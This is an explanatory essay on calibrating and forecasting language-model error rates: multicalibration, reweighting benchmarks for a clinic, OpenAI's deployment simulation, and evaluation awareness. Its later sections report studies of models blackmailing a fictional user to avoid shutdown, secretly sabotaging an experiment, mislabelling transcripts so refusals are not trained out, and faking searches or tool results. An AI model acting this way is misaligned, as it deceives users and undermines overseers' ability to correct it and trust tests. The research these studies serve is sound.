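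Groups made more of a difference in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024). Liu and Wu had two models write biographies of 8,541 people, split the biographies into separate claims and scored each claim for how likely it was to be true. They used people's recorded attributes, alone and in pairs, to define 77 overlapping subgroups. After ordinary calibration of one set of scores, the root-mean-square calibration error was about 1.5 percentage points over all claims but about 24 in one subgroup. When they included the subgroups in the calibration, the error in the worst subgroup fell to about 8 points.

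In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) add groups based on how the model reached its answer. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they reply. The researchers had a language model answer questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. They grouped prompts by these answers as well as by topic.

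One set of answers shows why calibrating by topic alone may not be enough. A predictor calibrated this way gave 70–80% confidence to some MMLU questions on computer security. Its average confidence on them was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were right. But only 50.0% were right when the chain of thought had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These percentages fit 17 correct answers out of 34 and 48 out of 53, so the difference is too large to be due to luck alone, though Fedorova and colleagues presumably chose a clear example.

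The method was tested on Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of questions. The table shows the average squared error on held-out answers. The baseline is histogram binning, which uses no groups.

| Calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
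| Chain-of-thought groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of group lowered the error by 4.5–15.0% compared with topics alone, and calibration within topics stayed about as good. Most of the total improvement still came from histogram binning. On three of the four sets, nearly all of the combined method's gain from grouping came from the chain-of-thought groups, but on PopQA the topics were more useful.

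Fedorova and colleagues prove that, with this kind of algorithm, new groups can lower the squared error only if they reveal something about the predictor's mistakes that the existing groups don't, and that even then they may not. The method also needs marked answers to prompts that are representative of the ones people will use it on.

The chain of thought is useful to the company because it is evidence about this particular reply, and the company can read it before deciding whether to pay for a review. If it goes back and forth between 5 ml and 15 ml, that could matter more than the topic or the language. But taking the chain of thought into account also puts the reply into more classes, and testers will have seen few replies that belong to all of them.

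### Does a score mean the same for everyone?

Calibration within groups is prominent in debates about fairness. Its supporters often say that if a risk score is calibrated for both black and white people, the score "means the same thing" for each person, whatever their race. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this is a reference class fallacy because they assume race is the right class for interpreting each person's score, when every person also belongs to many others.

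Hu's example has eight equally large groups of people, defined by race, age and sex, all with a risk score of 8 out of 10. The predicted outcome occurs for 80% of people of each race (white and black) and each age (20 and 35), so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the outcome occurs for 92.5% of the men and only 67.5% of the women. Emily is white, 20 and female, and 70% of people with that combination have the outcome. Her score of 8 could mean 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on whether she is classed by race or age, by sex, or by all three, and calibration by race doesn't determine which.

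The developers could try to fix this by adding sex to the collection. They would raise every man's score to 92.5% and lower every woman's to 67.5%, and the averages by race and by age would still be 80%. But Emily's 67.5% would cover four groups of women whose actual frequencies are 60%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Adding all eight combinations of race, age and sex would separate those groups, but Emily also belongs to classes outside the collection, such as people with a disability or people with a particular job. Multicalibration may therefore make the scores more accurate without making equal scores mean the same thing. Hu concludes that it makes progress only insofar as it approaches a solution to the reference class problem.

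Hu goes too far in saying that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group. Hu's reason is that for any other predictor, we could define a group that contains just the people it gets wrong. But nobody could pick out that group without already knowing the outcomes, and Salmon's definition of a homogeneous class excludes such groups for that reason. A predictor that gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin is imperfect but calibrated on every group of tosses that anyone could choose in advance. The rest of Hu's argument doesn't depend on that claim. With limited data, developers can check only some of the groups that people could choose in advance, and they have no reason to think that these include the right one for every person.

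Hu adds that unless we know the right class for each person, we can't tell whether calibration within the chosen groups gives equal scores the same meaning. But if we do know it, we can look up the frequency in that class and don't need the calibration.

Roth and Tolbert could accept nearly all of this, since they say that the individual problem remains. The dispute is about how much that matters when an institution makes thousands of predictions.

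### Right on average, wrong for one

The best reply to Hu is that the company is choosing a policy, and the cost of a policy depends only on averages. If it reviews the replies in a set *R* and sends out those in a set *U* unreviewed, the total cost in euros is

$$5\,|R|+20\sum_{e\in U}F(e).$$

Classes may depend on the predictor's own output, so one of them can be *U*, the set of prompts to which the predictor gives a probability below 25%. If the predictor is within one percentage point of the truth on *U*, the company's forecast of its losses is off by at most 20 cents per unreviewed reply. If it is also right at every score, no other rule based on the scores alone would cost less. Detommaso and colleagues mean roughly this when they say that people can safely use such scores "as if they were true probabilities".

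The reply works well for common prompts with moderate stakes, but less well for rare prompts with high stakes. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is a question in Portuguese about a blood thinner, sent at night. An error costs €20,000, and the only way to check the model's answer is to call out a doctor for €5,000, so the threshold is again 25%. The predictor gives these prompts a 10% chance of error, so nobody calls a doctor, but the model actually gets half of them wrong.

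Among 100,000 prompts, there will be about ten of these questions, with five errors instead of the one that the predictor implies. Four extra errors raise the overall error rate by 0.004 percentage points, which no realistic tolerance would detect. Yet the five errors cost €100,000, when calling a doctor all ten times would have cost €50,000. For comparison, 10,000 errors at the usual €20 would cost €200,000. (If the pharmacist could check these replies for €5, the threshold would be 0.025%, and the company should review them whether the error rate is 10% or 50%.)

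The company could require the predictor to be right about average costs instead of average errors. The blood thinner questions would then count for much more, because the unexpected errors add 80 cents to the average cost per prompt. But a sample of 34,000 prompts would contain only three or four of these questions, so the testers would probably miss the problem unless they wrote more such questions. To do that, someone has to realise in advance that night-time questions about blood thinners in Portuguese might form a separate class.

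Getting its averages right in euros only helps a company choose a good policy for itself. A patient who asks about her blood thinner sends one prompt, and has to decide whether to follow the reply or wait for a doctor. One multicalibrated predictor might put the chance that the reply is wrong at 10%, and another at 50%. Hu calls it "cold comfort" to tell people that a score is right on average for a group they belong to, and that seems fair here. The patient would learn more if she were told that the two predictors disagree about her prompt.

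## Does a frequency measured in testing carry over to a deployment?

Suppose the clinic with the 25% limit on errors wants to let its patients use the model from the dosage example. It needs to know how often the model will be wrong in its own *deployment context*, meaning the users, system prompt, tools and mix of prompts at a particular place of use. Nobody has used the model there yet, so the clinic's future error rate is unknown. Like John Smith, the clinic's deployment is a single case that belongs to several classes. It is medical, mostly Portuguese-speaking, and connected to a database of medicines. Other deployments of each kind will probably have different error rates, and anyone pooling them would have to answer Efron's question "Which others?" again.

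The headline 10% is the rate for deployments with the same mix of prompts as the benchmark. The clinic has a different mix. Dosage questions make up 40% of its prompts and 10% of the benchmark's, and Portuguese prompts make up 60% of the clinic's and 5% of the benchmark's.

### Reweighting to the clinic's mix

The usual correction is to average the subgroups' error rates again, using the deployment's shares instead of the benchmark's. If stratum *h* has an error rate $r_h$ in the benchmark and makes up a share $q_h$ of the deployment's prompts, the estimate is

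$$r_{\text{deployment}}=\sum_h q_h\,r_h .$$

Weighting by topic gives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 8.9%, or 13.3%. Weighting by language gives 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 8.9%, or 21.6%. Both calculations use correct counts and the clinic's true shares, yet they disagree, so the conflict between reference classes applies to a whole deployment as well as to a single prompt.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that testers publish scores weighted in this way for a few standard settings, because a subject that dominates one deployment may be rare in another. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) changed the weights of the prompts in four benchmarks. Scores changed by up to 10%, and some models moved five places in rankings of up to 14 models. Some of the weights were random, and random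 weights rarely favour one kind of prompt consistently. A real deployment does favour some kinds consistently, so it can change a score more, as the clinic's mix does here. They also observed that no distribution of prompts is correct for everyone, because the right one depends on the user's application.

Reweighting assumes that only the mix changes. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, state this formally. If *z* is the stratum and *y* is the outcome, the deployment's distribution *Q* and the benchmark's distribution *P* must satisfy

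$$Q(z,y)=Q(z)\,P(y\mid z).$$

In words, the share of each stratum may differ, but the error rate within it must stay the same.

This assumption fails for the clinic when the strata are topics. The model gets 8.9% of the benchmark's prompts on other topics wrong, but only 5% of those prompts are in Portuguese. If 60% were, the error rate would be about 22%. Stratifying by both topic and language fixes this problem, but the estimate then depends on how much the two overlap in the clinic's prompts.

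| Dosage questions in Portuguese, as a share of the clinic's prompts | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% (no dosage question is in Portuguese) | 26.7% |
| 24% (language is unrelated to topic) | 21.1% |
| 40% (every dosage question is in Portuguese) | 17.3% |

If the top row applies, the clinic would have to bar the model, even though both simpler estimates are below 25%. It can find out which row applies by sorting a few hundred of its patients' messages, which doesn't require a pharmacist.

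A harder problem is that these estimates depend heavily on the ten Portuguese dosage questions in the benchmark, which make up 0.5% of the benchmark but represent 24% of the clinic's prompts in the middle row. The 95% interval for the error rate on these questions is about 6% to 51%, which alone puts the clinic's error rate anywhere from about 18% to 28%. Zhang and colleagues derive a way to make such weighted scores more precise with automatic marks, but their experiments test only the subgroup estimates.

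Even with plenty of data, weighting by topic and language wouldn't correct for other differences, such as a clinic's patients being mostly elderly and taking several medicines at once.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already runs an earlier model can test the new model on real conversations instead of choosing features. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series.

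Williams and colleagues sampled users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after software had removed identifying details. They kept each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and the new model wrote the next reply. A third model graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that OpenAI forbids or false claims about what a tool had returned. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour was the forecast. After the release, the same grader marked replies from real conversations with the new model, so that the researchers could compare the forecast with the actual rate. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

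This is direct inference from a much better reference class than a benchmark, because the prompts come from the people who will use the new model. The outcomes are also rarer than in the dosage example, where the model gets one question in five wrong. Most of these misbehaviours occur in between a few and a few hundred replies per 100,000.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts chosen because they had led earlier models to misbehave. Among the cases that both methods covered and in which the actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing test.

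Those percentages come from 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the chosen prompts got 7. Three of the chosen prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the chosen prompts on that topic, so they predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the chosen prompts got 7. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation got 20 right and the chosen prompts got 16. The simulation's lead is smaller in both of these comparisons than in the headline percentages.

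### Better than last time's rate?

The simulation's predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. The simulation's correlation for the 20 misbehaviours of GPT-5.4 is about 0.88, calculated from the published rates. Assuming that the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, would stay the same gives about 0.87.

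The main statistical test gives the same result. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous rate on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but not on average. It did better on 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and on 3 of the other 9. Its record on the larger changes is only limited reassurance, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

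An average also hides how much individual forecasts varied in accuracy. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error over all the forecasts is a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted that false claims about tools would rise from 65 per 100,000 replies to 198, and the actual rate was 207. Last time's rate could not have given that valuable warning. But for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as though it had searched for something, the simulation predicted 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while last time's rate of 11 was too low by a factor of about three. An error that large was unusual, but a developer looking at a reassuring forecast wouldn't know whether it had a similar error.

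Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the simulation after the release and froze new forecasts before looking at the real results. They later found they had copied one of the GPT-5.2 rates as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a worse forecast than it was. The simulation had seemed slightly better on average, though not significantly so, but this advantage disappeared when the mistake was corrected.

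### Changed prompts or a faulty replay?

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the replay differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, those that people had held with GPT-5.2 and those that they later held with GPT-5.4 itself. Let $r(5.4)$ be the actual rate, and let $r(5.4\to 5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to the GPT-5.2 conversations. Then

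$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)} .$$

The left-hand side is the full error. The ratio of $r(5.4)$ to $r(5.4\to5.4)$ compares real replies with replayed ones for the same period, so it measures the error from the replay. The other ratio compares new conversations with old ones under the same replay, so it measures the error from changed prompts. The two errors can cancel each other out if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below.

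The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the replay therefore accounts for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, which they have since corrected, between their software for generating replies and the software of the real service.

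This is good news for OpenAI because engineers can fix a replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask. It also shows how much a rate can depend on the software around the model, even when the words of the conversation are the same.

Usage changes too, even without a new model. Rates typically varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those weeks. The largest changes, however, came with new releases. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations would probably have improved their forecasts.

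### Chosen prompts and representative ones

OpenAI's older test used real prompts, but they were a poor sample. GPT-5.4 gave a forbidden reply to 21% of the chosen prompts about harassment, compared with about 0.06% of replies in real use. To predict rates in real use from test rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line on a logarithmic scale to the results for three earlier models. For help with non-violent crimes, the line predicted that GPT-5.4 would give 0.7 forbidden replies per 100,000, while the simulation predicted 12.0 and the actual rate was 11.4.

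Chosen prompts are still useful for finding rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. Testers can look for such failures with prompts designed to cause them, or extrapolate from elicitation probabilities.

Testers could also combine the two approaches by sampling risky conversations more often and giving each one less weight. For example, if they include questions about blood thinners at 100 times the normal rate, each should count for a hundredth as much as an ordinary prompt. This reweighting works when testers know how they selected the prompts. Williams and colleagues propose it for future versions.

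### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the study repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to earlier models. Three GPT-5 models each wrote new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

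*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates. The prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviours most closely linked to tool use or long tasks as for the others. This is understandable, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

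WildChat can therefore give a rough idea of how a model behaves in ordinary chat, even though the conversations are more than two years old. But an old chat on a similar topic isn't necessarily a good guide to how a model behaves in a long task with tools.

### From consumer chats to one hospital

Williams and colleagues studied conversations from only part of OpenAI's traffic. They left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the company's programming interface (API), and users of the coding agent Codex. They also left out employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They say their rates are most representative of the remaining traffic.

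A hospital would normally use the model through one of the services left out of the sample, with its own system prompt and access to patients' records. Even if the sample included hospital questions, we could infer very little about them from the average. Suppose they made up 0.1% of the conversations. GPT-5.4 made false claims about tools in about 0.2% of its replies, so it could have made them in every reply to a hospital question without exceeding that average.

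The average is more useful for comparing releases. If a new model makes false claims about tools three times as often in consumer chats, a hospital has good reason to check for them before switching, although its own rate might rise by more or less. A company whose customers type everyday questions into a plain chat window could rely on the figures more directly.

The clinic could run its own replay. Suppose it runs the model on 500 messages that patients sent to its nurses, and pays a pharmacist €5 to mark each reply. For €2,500, it would get an error rate for its own mix of patients, without having to decide whether topic, language or age matters most. If 105 replies were wrong, the rate would be 21%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 25%. About 120 of the messages might be dosage questions in Portuguese, twelve times as many as in the benchmark.

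This would give the clinic better evidence for its decision than any weighting of the benchmark, if people write to a chatbot much as they write to a nurse. But 500 messages aren't enough to find rare failures. If a misbehaviour occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, the clinic would have an 84% chance of never seeing it.

A hospital whose model looks up records must also decide what the tools should return during a replay, since letting an untested model act on live records would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, then asked a language model to tell the real runs from the imitations. It initially mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model had the original conversation, the code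 as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to outside services. A hospital could try the same with its own records, but an outside tester usually couldn't.

### Prompts that look like tests

Test prompts may also differ from real ones because they look like tests. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise this *evaluation awareness*. If this awareness affects replies, then looking like a test matters in the same way as language or topic in the clinic's case, since it is common in the benchmark and rare in use.

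Williams and colleagues measured three signs of test awareness in conversations with GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for any reasoning about how people oversee it.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
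|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning concerns oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In the simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations, and the separate copy classified 5.1% of the conversations as tests. The clues were usually obvious, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

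It isn't clear how much this recognition changes replies. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 2% of runs when its reasoning mentions a test and in 10% of other runs. If 26.8% of test runs mention one, the measured rate will be 7.9%, but the rate in real use will be close to 10%. Testers could correct for this by reweighting the runs, but only if the reasoning reliably mentions a test whenever the model has recognised one.

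The evidence suggests it doesn't. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal numbers of six models to partly separate test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the internal measure poorly predicted which replies did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking a model afterwards whether a conversation was a test doesn't show whether it recognised the test while replying. The 98.9–100% in the table therefore shows how easy the tests are to identify, not how often recognition affected the result.

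Several studies link reasoning about tests to more refusals and better safety scores, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). But a plain comparison can mislead, because the prompts that lead a model to mention a test may also be the ones it would refuse anyway. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) tried to avoid this problem by removing the sentence about a test from the model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there. Leaving the sentence in raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points when it was about a safety test. The rise was 0.8 points when it was about a test of ability, which could be chance. These effects are small, but in other experiments the size and direction of the effect varied by model.

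A test can be representative of deployment even if the model recognises it as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic setting, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results. If real users ask for the same suspicious-looking tasks, the model will presumably be just as suspicious of them. For example, a patient who copies a textbook question about dosage gives the model the same clues as a benchmark does. But fake tool results occur only in tests, so testers should try to remove them.

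In the same study, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of runs with reasoning switched on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The scenarios gave the models chances to sabotage safety research, and Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. If so, runs in which the model lacked that confidence would be the wrong reference class for predicting what it does when it has it.

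### How far do scenario frequencies reach?

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed these up with new invented scenarios. In one, a model working as a research agent has objected to an experiment and can secretly alter it. An automated auditor plays the people and simulates the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs.

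In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini mentioned in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). The standard error of that difference is about 23 percentage points, so these runs don't show whether recognising a test makes sabotage more or less likely. Lynch and colleagues also say they can't rule out that Gemini recognised the test in the other eight runs without saying so.

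These counts show that Gemini 3.1 Pro can behave this way and that the behaviour wasn't a one-off. The 95% interval for its rate in this scenario is about 34% to 74%. But the counts can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced striking failures and refined this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might behave worse in a different version of the scenario.

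Scenario frequencies are more informative when researchers change one detail and keep everything else the same. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when the instructions said that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and 3.3% of the time when they said that the opposite label would be used for this purpose. This difference is strong evidence that the stated consequence affected the labels. It also shows how much a frequency can depend on one sentence, and instructions in deployment might contain either version of that sentence or neither.

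Converting Gemini's 55% into a frequency for real use requires knowing how often real research agents end up in a situation like the one in the scenario. If it happens in one session in a thousand, and the model behaves as it did in the test, the scenario would account for 55 cases of secret sabotage per 100,000 sessions. If it happens in one session in a million, it would account for about one case per 1.8 million sessions. Either figure would leave out any sabotage in situations that the researchers never tried.
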